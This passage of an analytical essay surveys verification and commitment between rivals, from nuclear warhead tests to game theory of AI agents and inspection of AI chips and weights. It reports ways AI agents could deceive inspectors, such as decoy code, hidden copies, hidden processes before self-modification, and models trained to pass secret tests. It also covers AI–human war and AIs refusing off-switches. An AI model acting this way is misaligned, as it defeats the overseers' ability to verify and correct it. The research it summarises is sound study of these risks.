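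In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues doubt that the method is truly zero-knowledge. The detectors reveal nothing if the test succeeds, but if the objects don't match, or someone has aligned them slightly wrong, part of the hidden negative shows through. If the beam never switches on, the inspectors see all of it. Small errors could also add up over many inspections and reveal the design. Inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trusted it, but that demonstration would leak information too.

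The reviewers also point out that the test shows only that objects are alike. All the objects a host has declared could match and still be empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead that they trust, and they must guard it continuously between inspections. An AI agent that wanted to prove its honesty by comparison would similarly need another agent that both sides already knew to be honest.

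### Later experiments

Fast neutrons interact with different isotopes in similar ways, so a host might fool the Princeton method by substituting a less valuable kind of plutonium. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, use slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. To protect the design, the host adds a filter of secret composition to the beam. The inspectors see the combined absorption of filter and warhead and cannot separate the two, but two identical objects measured through the same filter give the same result.

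Engel and Danagoulian had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten. Their method distinguished a cylinder that was 90 percent molybdenum from one that was 50 percent after about five minutes of measurement per object. They also built a box that looked identical to the cylinder from the front. It passed the first test but failed when they turned both objects by 45 degrees.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, addressed the problem of trusting the electronics by replacing digital chips with a circuit of about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons in two time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly and one in which it does not, and displays each count on a row of lights. The ratio between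 the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference is six times the measurement error.

The inspectors can also let the host check the equipment without taking the host's word for the result. If they supply ten copies of an instrument and the host takes apart any eight, the chance that two rigged copies both escape inspection is 1 in 45. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the wrong shape. No state has ever verified the dismantlement of another's warheads under a treaty.

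These tests come close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of inspectors who learn only about compliance, but only when checking whether a declared object is a real warhead. For that purpose, they ease the trade-off more than any earlier method. They cannot find undeclared warheads. To look for those, inspectors would need access to military sites, where they could again learn much that had nothing to do with the treaty.

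Inspectors can learn a design by repeating a test often enough, even if each test reveals almost nothing. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated a related X-ray method in which each measurement produces a single number. They reconstructed spheres with one, two or three layers from 1,030 of these numbers with 1 percent noise. They left out the secret filter and assumed the object was perfectly round with a known center, so a real warhead would be much harder to reconstruct.

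Engel and Danagoulian guard against this by changing the filter each time they turn the objects, and they cite earlier work suggesting that two or three random angles are enough to expose a fake. A treaty could therefore limit inspectors to a handful of measurements. Limiting the tests would be harder with a copy of an AI agent, because inspectors might want to try it in thousands of staged situations before they trusted it. Each response could reveal something about what its owner would accept.

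## Conflicts that perfect inspection would leave

Some conflicts would still happen even if two rivals could read each other's strength, aims and programs without error. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with colleagues, Clifton lists the ways rational agents can end up in a costly conflict, meaning an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. The list builds on Fearon's explanations for war. Fearon assumed that states find a good equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton drops that assumption and so adds coordination failures to the list.

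### What disclosure and commitment can each remove

| Cause of conflict | Disclosure alone | Disclosure with binding commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private information | Removes it if disclosing is safe | Removes it |
| Inability to commit to a deal | Does not remove it | Removes it |
| An indivisible prize | Does not remove it | Removes it if the sides can draw lots |
| Settling on a bad equilibrium | Does not remove it | Makes a better equilibrium possible, but does not ensure it |
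| Incompatible commitments | Does not remove it | Does not remove it, and can make it worse |
| Preferences that favor conflict | Does not remove it | Does not remove it if no deal beats fighting |

Even if inspection revealed everything, two countries could still fight over something they cannot divide. Suppose they both want a holy site worth 1 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would do each of them damage worth 0.1. Tossing a coin for the site is worth 0.5 to each country on average, while war is worth only 0.4. But the country that loses the toss gets nothing and could still expect 0.4 from fighting, so the deal fails unless both can bind themselves to accept the result.

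Even agents that can commit may settle on a bad equilibrium, as when both players in a Stag Hunt play safe because each expects the other to. Clifton thinks this is unlikely. An agent might also submit a program that always defects because it fears its counterpart will punish cooperative programs, though Clifton finds this implausible too.

Clifton argues informally that the full list covers all but a few edge cases. The argument uses the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which shows that at least one equilibrium avoids the conflict if agents know everything about each other, can make conditional commitments and can toss a shared coin. If every equilibrium of a game is wasteful, at least one of these conditions must therefore be missing.

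### When power is about to shift

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, with nothing hidden. A would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later. Each side loses 0.1 in a war, and a war now decides who gets the prize in both periods.

Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. If A keeps the peace, the most B can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period B will set the terms, and A will have to accept 0.2, because war would then be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A. Peace therefore gives A at most 1.2, so A attacks, and B gets 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5.

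Both sides would do better if B could bind itself to leave A 0.4 in the second period, which would give A 1.4 and B 0.6 in total. Any binding promise between 0.3 and 0.5 would work. Without a way to bind itself, B would have a reason to break the promise once B was strong, since new terms would give it 0.8 in the second period instead of 0.6. B may intend today to keep the promise, and a perfect inspection would confirm this, but A also has to worry about what B will want later.

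Making war more destructive does little to deter A. As long as A could still gain something by fighting later, it lowers the value of attacking now and the value of A's later threat by the same amount. How far A's chance of winning will fall matters more. If A expected it to fall only to 0.5, peace would be worth up to 1.4 and A would not attack. With these payoffs, A attacks only if its later chance is below 0.4.

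Inspection can even cause this war. If A wrongly believed that its chance of winning would stay at 0.7, it would expect at least 0.6 in the second period and would accept 0.7 in the first. An accurate report that B was growing stronger would make A attack, and the two sides would lose a total of 0.2.

Clifton suggests that B could commit not to grow stronger, or to compensate A for its weaker position. AIs might also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. But they may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can build one. An AI that stops to make itself more trustworthy may also fall behind its rivals.

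### Whether a leading state could promise restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make a promise like B's. They consider whether powerful AI might give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but fear of it might lead rivals to attack before the United States got it. To show restraint, the United States would have to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

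Two problems make this harder than an ordinary promise. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The country's aims may also change, because new leaders take office or the old ones find they can dominate everyone else. Perfect inspection could only show what American leaders want now, so it would not solve either problem.

Spending money to show good faith does not help, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack. It would spend as much as a restrained state would, then wait. Breaking a public promise could shame a leader, but a state that no longer needed other countries might not care.

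Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. In the two-period example, B gains 0.2 by breaking its promise, so a deposit worth more than 0.2 would deter it from doing so. One version would place many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and an aggressive United States might seize the chips as it attacked.

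A more ambitious option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. Even if inspectors could confirm that a system would always refuse, it might still produce ordinary research useful for other weapons, or help build a successor that does not refuse. Patell and Guest warn that locking in a system's behavior across generations would also make its mistakes hard to correct.

They conclude that it is difficult for the United States to promise restraint when rivals are sure that it will gain the advantage and would abuse it. Such a promise is more feasible when rivals are unsure, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. Inspection that disclosed everything would end the scare if the advantage were impossible, but if the advantage were real, disclosure would remove the doubt that makes modest reassurance sufficient.

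### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AIs that have opposing goals, can plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power and a lack of obvious limits on fighting.

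Inspection would help most with disagreement about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. But even if both sides had all the facts, they might reach different conclusions, because they may analyze data differently and would have no earlier war of this kind to learn from. If both were too confident of winning, no division would satisfy them, as in Fearon's $100 example when each side feels sure of victory.

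Shifts in power would remain a problem because AIs are likely to keep improving, perhaps in sudden jumps. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rivals can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, so jumps may be the most dangerous. Some of the main disputes would also be about power itself, such as whether AIs accept an off-switch or humans let AIs improve themselves. Either concession would shift power to the other side, which could then demand more.

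The third cause concerns how far a war would spread. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human armies have often relied on limits that both sides recognize without discussing them, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centers may be inside human cities. Knowing everything about the other side would not create a limit that both regard as obvious.

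Goldstein's proposals include slowing the growth of AI capabilities, giving AIs their own territory and encouraging trade with them. Some conflict with each other. He suggests designing AIs to reason like humans so that humans and AIs agree more easily, but also building AIs that think very differently from one another so that they struggle to unite against humans. He argues that the risk of war is significant but does not estimate it, and his case depends on AIs becoming a rival power with goals of their own.

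### Commitments that collide

The ability to commit solves the shifting-power problem but creates another. Suppose two sides each bind themselves to demand 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of a prize before seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to more than 1, the sides clash and both get nothing.

Each side thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other will demand 0.3 of the total and a 20 percent chance that it will demand 0.5. Demanding 0.5 then gives a certain 0.5, while demanding 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on average, because incompatible demands leave both with nothing. The higher demand is better whenever the chance that the other side demands 0.3 exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent. Both sides therefore demand 0.7 and clash, although an even split would have given each of them 0.5.

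Inspection beforehand could not have prevented this clash, because neither side had yet made the commitment that caused it. More accurate beliefs would not always prevent a clash either. In one equilibrium, each side demands 0.7 with probability 4/7 and 0.3 with probability 3/7. Each has correct beliefs about the other's probabilities, and neither can gain by switching to another of the three demands, but they still clash about a third of the time.

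If A commits first and B can verify that A will insist on 0.7, B takes 0.3 and they avoid the clash. But this rewards whoever commits first, so both sides have a reason to commit early, before they know much about each other. Better verification makes an early commitment more valuable.

Clifton suggests a fallback in which agents commit in advance to bargain again if their demands conflict, and once more if that round fails. But a badly designed fallback can encourage greed. Suppose each side gets 0.2 after a clash instead of nothing. Demanding 0.7 then beats demanding 0.5 if the chance that the opponent is cautious is above 60 percent, whereas without the fallback it would have to be above 71 percent.

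### Preferences that favor conflict

Agents can also fight because they want to. An agent might be purely spiteful, caring only about harming its opponent, or so unforgiving that it would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than it wanted. Clifton considers these extremes unlikely but expects that weaker versions could make other causes of conflict worse.

In Fearon's $100 example, both sides prefer a split to war if it gives side A between $30 and $70. If each side also valued a $1 loss to the other as much as a 50-cent gain of its own, that range would shrink to between about $43 and $57. If each valued the other's loss as much as an equal gain of its own, no split would be better than war for both. A preference for gambling could also shrink the range.

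Such preferences can arise without anyone designing them. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by giving up some of its own score to reduce another's. An AI that learns from human behavior may also mistake people's errors for their goals. For example, people often assume that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss, and an AI could interpret this as spite. If an inspection revealed such preferences before deployment, developers would have a chance to retrain the agent. If a rival discovered them later, the rival would have good reason to prepare for conflict.

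The war model in Patell and Guest can show what happens when inspection reveals real hostility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would lose 1 by attacking early, but would lose 5 by waiting if the leading state turned out to be aggressive.

| Chance that the leading state is aggressive | Chance of war without inspection | Chance of war with inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
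| 30% | 100% | 30% |

If the rival sees a 10 percent chance that the leading state is aggressive, it expects to lose 0.5 on average by waiting, so it waits. If it could inspect the leading state, it would attack whenever it found aggression. War would become more likely, but the rival's average loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. At 30 percent, the rival would lose 1.5 on average by waiting, so it attacks unless inspection shows that it is safe. Inspection would therefore prevent war when suspicion is high. When suspicion is low, it would cause war, though the rival may still be better off fighting than trusting a state that plans to destroy it.

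### How credible threats can do harm

Tools that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Clifton warns that better commitments could lead agents to threaten each other more often and raise the total losses from conflict, and notes that this happens in some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal models.

Suppose A can destroy something worth 0.5 to B, losing 0.1 itself, and demands 0.3 for not doing so. If A cannot commit, B can ignore the threat, because A would gain nothing by carrying it out. If A can show that its program will carry out the threat, B does better by paying, unless B has already bound itself to refuse. Let r be the chance that B has done so. If A must commit before finding out whether B has, the threat is worth 0.3(1 − r) − 0.1r to A on average, which is positive whenever r is below 75 percent. When r is 50 percent, A gains 0.1 on average, but half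 of its threats are carried out, and the two sides together lose 0.6 each time.

If A could inspect B before making a threat, it would make one only when B would give in. Nothing would be destroyed, but B would still lose 0.3. B would then have another reason to commit early, by binding itself to refuse before A made its threat.

One proposed safeguard against extortion is a surrogate goal. Developers would design an AI to respond to threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against things its overseers value. An extortionist could then threaten the harmless act instead, and little would be lost if the extortionist followed through.

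### Races in which knowledge raises the risk

Openness can also do harm when rivals are racing to build a dangerous technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Enmity measures how bad it is for a team to lose. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team does not care who wins.

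For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Enmity 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing, not even its own capability, has no reason to reduce safety, because the extra risk of disaster cancels the gain in its chance of winning. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams reduce safety to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A team that leads by 0.1 can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is 0.1 or lower, because a rival that took no precautions would overtake a more careful leader.

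In the second row, where there is less enmity and capability matters less relative to risk-taking, letting teams see each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues thus found that openness sometimes helps, and they also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, using a number m to set how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 77 percent when m is 6. In their main numerical example, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners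 gains little even in a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager therefore suggest that openness is most useful early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed.

Cold War history offers examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 ICBMs and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented much of this buildup. But when the Soviet Union showed its lead by launching the satellite Sputnik, the United States sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

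They also argue that states which know they are far behind will often give up the race and develop technology safely. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, people chose unsafe development more readily when they fell behind, which gives some reason to doubt this claim. Certainty that superintelligence is possible may also be dangerous. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), it encourages countries to race, while moderate doubt makes a pause rational in more situations because neither side can be sure that racing ahead would succeed.

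*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can respond to each other as they go, and whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection generally helps, but Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational. A firm can then wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. More transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, though a further increase restores it.

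In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm keeps to the pace of safety research because, if its rival sees it speed up, the rival will start racing too. But new models stay hidden inside a company for some time before release, and a firm can use that time to build a lead its rival cannot close.

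The effect of this delay depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose a firm's profits grow at 40 percent a year from its own full-speed work and shrink at 20 percent a year from its rival's. Safety research moves at half of full speed, firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and getting ahead of safety research carries a constant disaster risk of 15 percent a year. With these invented numbers, the joint slowdown is an equilibrium only if new models become public within about 3.1 years. If the risk were below 10 percent, the slowdown would fail even if each firm could immediately see everything the other did, because racing would be too profitable. At 20 percent or more, it could last however long models stayed hidden, because each firm would fear the disaster enough to hold back anyway. Inspection therefore makes a difference only when the risk is between 10 and 20 percent, and for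 that range Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track models that companies have built but not yet released.

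## Proving that the program shown is the program in use

Agents can gain from reading each other's programs only if they can authenticate them, that is, establish that the program shown is the one that will be used. Suppose A runs DUPOC in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and B shows A the text of DUPOC but runs a program that always defects. A's program validly proves that the text it was shown cooperates, so A cooperates and gets −1, while B defects and gets 3.

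A does not need to be certain that B's file is genuine. If q is the chance that it is, cooperating is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 to A on average. Defecting is worth 0, because a real DUPOC would defect in response. A should therefore cooperate if q is above one third. If betrayal left A with −9 instead of −1, q would have to be above 9/11, about 82 percent.

A also has to know that the program controls what B does, and that it will still do so when B has to carry out its side of the deal. Clifton's agenda illustrates the problem of control with two robots that play a game by pressing buttons. Each robot's program specifies which button it will press, but its body may press another. A second controller in the arm or an owner with a remote override could cause this even if the program file were genuine.

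Formal models rule these problems out by definition. Duclaux and colleagues, for example, define a player's move as the output of the program that the player submitted. They note that earlier work assumes transparency, and they relax that assumption by letting a program receive incomplete information about its opponent. That information still depends on the program the opponent submitted, so no player can show a decoy.

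### How an agent could know it had a true copy

In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggested that agents could inspect copies of each other. A reader asked online how anyone would know that a copy was real. One of the three agreed that people can overstate the case for optimism if they skip this problem, and knew of no paper on open-source game theory that really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other's actual code. The three had assumed in their series that advanced AIs might find solutions people cannot foresee. But the one who replied added that AIs might also find new ways to deceive each other, and was unsure whether the solutions or the deception would have the advantage.

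The need to prove that the program shown is the program in use leaves a large gap in the theory. Clifton argues that agents will use conditional disclosure whenever it is feasible. Problems with authentication could make it infeasible. So could complexity, since the only way to learn how willing a large society of AIs is to fight may be to run computationally intensive simulations of what it would do.

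Another reader suggested letting the inspector read and copy the code and weights directly from the machines the agent is using to communicate. This is better than accepting a file by message, because a cheating agent would have to keep a decoy running on a working machine. But the machine could hold a modified copy while the original runs elsewhere. The inspector would have to track every copy, including any that stay offline until triggered. Being copied is also risky for the agent, especially if it has no copies elsewhere.

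A digital signature is not enough by itself, because it shows only that a message came from someone who holds a particular secret key. An agent that knows its own key can use it to sign messages written by a different program. The agent must therefore have no access to the key and no way to share its signing channel. The same reader thought this would probably require a third party that the inspector trusts, perhaps one that runs the server.

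An agent could also hand control to a mechanism so simple that nothing could be hidden in it. Leskelä's 2020 survey of commitment methods cites Cold War systems that could presumably launch Soviet nuclear weapons in response to sensor readings, with little human involvement. A reader of the survey proposed a less extreme version, in which an agent binds itself to use a particular neural network, for instance through a blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers, which can also run programs automatically). That could determine who controls money held on the blockchain, but not who controls an army. Leskelä adds that simple mechanisms adapt badly to surprises and cannot express most complicated deals. A clever agent may also arrange the mechanism's surroundings so that it can defect anyway.

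### Building a new agent together

Agents could avoid authenticating old code by building something new under joint supervision. Dai's *trade or merge?* presents this as the attraction of merging, and compares the AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the company working toward its owners' goals.

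Dai later described a procedure for merging AIs, building on an idea from Tim Freeman. A and B watch together as a new machine is assembled and loaded with an agreed program. A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down. B never has to check A's old code, because it saw A's replacement being built. If B also hands over its resources, the machine can act for both.

Either side might be tempted to back out once the machine is ready. Dai would therefore have the machine carry out the joint plan only if both sides transfer their resources. If only A does, the machine acts exactly as A would have alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both transfer. If B holds back, the machine defects, as A would have, and B gets at most 0.

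Dai acknowledged that the proposal assumes the necessary technology exists. Both sides would have to trust the factory's own chips, which is the difficulty nuclear inspectors face with information barriers. Watching the factory also does not reveal what either side has kept outside it. B could transfer only the resources that A knows about and keep a hidden reserve and a copy of its old program.

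The new machine also needs a goal. One suggestion is to have it maximize a weighted sum of the two AIs' goals, but this can neglect one goal completely. Suppose the weights are equal, and each unit of resources produces either 1 unit of what A wants or 2 units of what B wants. The machine would then spend everything on B's goal. The AIs could instead bargain over the odds of a lottery that sets the weights. Dai argues that human control is a further obstacle, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that does not.

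### Arbiters and networks of trust

Leskelä considers having a far more capable system check whether agents intend to keep their promises. The system would not punish anyone. If several agents of similar ability build it together, none of them can easily bias it in secret.

It is unclear how much more capable the arbiter would have to be. Leskelä points out that people have about 86 billion neurons and still mostly cannot work out how a nematode worm with 302 neurons functions, even with a map of its connections. One reader replied that researchers may have the worm's wiring but not the strengths of its connections. An arbiter would have all of an agent's weights, so the comparison is probably too pessimistic. Even so, Leskelä expects an arbiter would have to rely partly on an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behavior.

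The agents would also have to pay for the arbiter to grow as they improved, and the benefits of more credible promises might not cover the expense. However, they might need the arbiter only until they had made most of their valuable agreements.

A smaller proposal from online discussions is for two agents to create a watchdog program together. Both agents can read the watchdog's code, and both let it read theirs continuously. It looks for forbidden patterns and publishes only whether each agent is complying. This protects secrets in much the same way as DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box, but the watchdog can't distinguish a decoy from the program an agent is running.

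Agents might also rely on others they already partly trust. In Leskelä's example, A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of a shared history. A and C can then use B to check their agreements. But trust weakens along a chain. If each link is 90 percent reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of three links is only about 73 percent reliable. Leskelä considers the step from this sketch to a practical system shaky, because the useful links depend mostly on what kinds of agents exist.

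These difficulties could have the benefit of making threats harder for AIs to prove than cooperative commitments. Leskelä expects this because a would-be trading partner has a reason to help with a long verification process, whereas the target of a threat does not. Simple automatic mechanisms are an exception, since they are well suited to threats of destruction.

### What can change after an inspection

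An agent that passes inspection today may rewrite itself tomorrow. Leskelä suggests that self-modification could also help, because early AI systems that are opaque to each other might redesign themselves to be easier to read, expecting to gain from being trusted. But before its redesign, an agent could secretly change something in the world, such as by starting an automatic process that will later seize a disputed asset. An inspector who then read every line of the new program would find nothing wrong. A rule that agents must disclose everything relevant would be impossibly strict, since even tiny differences in what two agents know could matter.

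Successors create a similar loophole, because an agent can keep its own promise and still build another agent that has made none. To close it, the promise would have to cover everything the agent might build, and the inspector would have to predict how the agent would judge designs that do not exist yet.

An agent can sometimes make a promise more believable by sending a delegate with different goals. For example, a company may hire a manager whose job is to keep it in a market whatever happens to its profits, so that rivals expect a fight if they enter. This works only if the owners cannot secretly replace the manager or change the instructions. Leskelä suggests training an AI delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches the training. But someone still has to carry out the deal, and that may require a more general agent that nobody has inspected.

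Reputation gives agents a reason to keep promises without inspection, but it is weakest when the stakes are rising. A dishonest agent will behave well in small deals if it expects a chance to betray everyone in a large one. One reader responded that if honesty in small deals persuades nobody, fewer dishonest agents will bother to fake it, and it will become better evidence again. That may give a good record some value, but a partner still can't learn from it what the agent will do when it no longer needs partners.

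### What inspectors could check in an agreement between states

Most current proposals for verifying AI agreements between states focus on computers, because building the most advanced systems takes large numbers of specialized chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A state would declare its large training runs and deployments, preferably in a way that protects its secrets. Inspectors would check that the declared models came from the declared data and code, and that they met agreed standards, such as a low score on a test of how much they help someone build weapons. Inspectors would also confirm that known data centers had no unexplained activity and that nobody was operating hidden ones.

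*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a state could show that it had not secretly carried out a large training run. Each data center logs what its chips do, and inspectors confirm the log and work out whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. In an invented example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 1.1 million or so are too few for a banned run that needs 5 million. But five such data centers working together would have about 5.4 million chip-hours unaccounted for, which is why Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

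Inspectors can test a log by repeating some of the work in it. If 5 percent of the entries are false, a random sample of 60 will include at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time. But inspectors will catch a false entry only if repeating the work shows that it is false. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool such partial checks is an unsolved problem. Running the same AI model twice can give slightly different results, so a small mismatch does not prove cheating. Inspectors would also have to repeat the work in a data center that both states trust not to leak it.

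Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what chips can do, so that inspectors have less to check. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. It could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join a large training run spread across many sites. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code.

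| Method | What it would check | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Almost any claim about a project | Usable now, but depend on how many insiders are loyal or can lie well |
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Usable now, if states allow access |
| Confidential computing | Which code ran on which data | Available now, but may not withstand a great power |
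| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Need chips that better resist tampering |
| Taps on connections between chips, and power sensors | Whether activity matches the declaration | Need research and suitable devices |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the log is accurate | Needs trusted data centers and better tests for faked data |

Confidential computing comes closest to showing whether a file is genuine. It uses security features built into a chip to run approved code on private data and show that the result came from that code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to confirm that a model has the same code and weights in testing and deployment. In *AI Verification* (2026), the political scientist Ben Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants could inspect the code,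 then run it on private data from several organizations without revealing the data to each other.

Harack thinks this approach is probably good enough for commercial models and could be used widely today. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because it wasn't designed to resist an attack by the United States or China. For that purpose he proposes hardware that makes a cryptographic commitment to each computation, which identifies the data without revealing it. The state would later bring the data to a neutral data center that both sides oversee, where inspectors could check it against the commitment and run their tests. The tests might have to stay secret too, because a state that knew them could train a model to pass them. Harack expects a full system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

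Such a system would not solve the problem of the two robots. A chip can show which program produced an instruction, but not whether the robot's arm obeyed it. A record that stops after the test cannot show which program was running a month later.

### Activity, hidden sites and aims

Arms control inspectors could count the missiles at a declared base and still miss others hidden elsewhere. AI inspectors would have the same problem with secret data centers. These may be hard to find, and many small ones can work together as one. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. This approach still depends on finding the chips that already exist and stopping smugglers.

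In *Proving the Negative* (2026), the AI researcher Mark Daley places large data centers between missile silos and biological laboratories. Their size and power use make them easier to find than a laboratory. But the same building may serve businesses, scientists and the armed forces, and a detailed record of its chips could show a rival how quickly a country can expand its computing power. The transparency–security trade-off therefore applies here too, and Daley considers it unproven that monitoring could provide evidence of compliance without exposing other secrets when the adversary is a state.

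Governments would also have to agree on how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. For AI, inspectors would also have to work quickly, because if they discovered a banned training run only after the state had copied the finished model, it would be too late to stop it.

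Finding a hidden copy of an agent would be harder than finding a hidden training run. Running a model can take far fewer chips than training it, so a copy could operate below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to keep the weights from leaving a closely monitored data center, but that would not help with a copy that left before monitoring began.

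None of these checks on chips and training runs would reveal an AI's aims. Two runs could use the same number of chips for the same time and produce one agent that keeps a ceasefire and another that breaks it. Daley describes monitoring computing power as a warning sign, and notes that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it spends longer reasoning. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AIs to refuse to violate international agreements, which would address their aims directly. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

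Diplomats have not yet agreed to anything close to these proposals. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but neither lets either country inspect the other's systems. The Paris Call of November 2026, which neither country signed, provides for outside testing only "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

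## What a neural network's weights reveal about its aims

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have solved the authentication problem, and A has an exact copy of the weights that B's agent will run. A can run the copy, examine it and retrain it. But the copy helps only if A can work out B's aims from it, which is hard to do with a neural network.

### Why weights are not source code

Anyone can read DUPOC's rule, "defect unless proof of cooperation", in its text, but a file of weights contains no written statement of a goal. Weights are numbers that training adjusts until the network produces the outputs its developers reward. The network converts each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and uses the weights to transform that list in dozens of steps before producing the next word. Any disposition to keep promises is probably spread across many weights that also have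 unrelated functions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a common explanation for part of the difficulty. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. An inspector may find that a neuron active when the agent considers betrayal is also active for recipes and train timetables.

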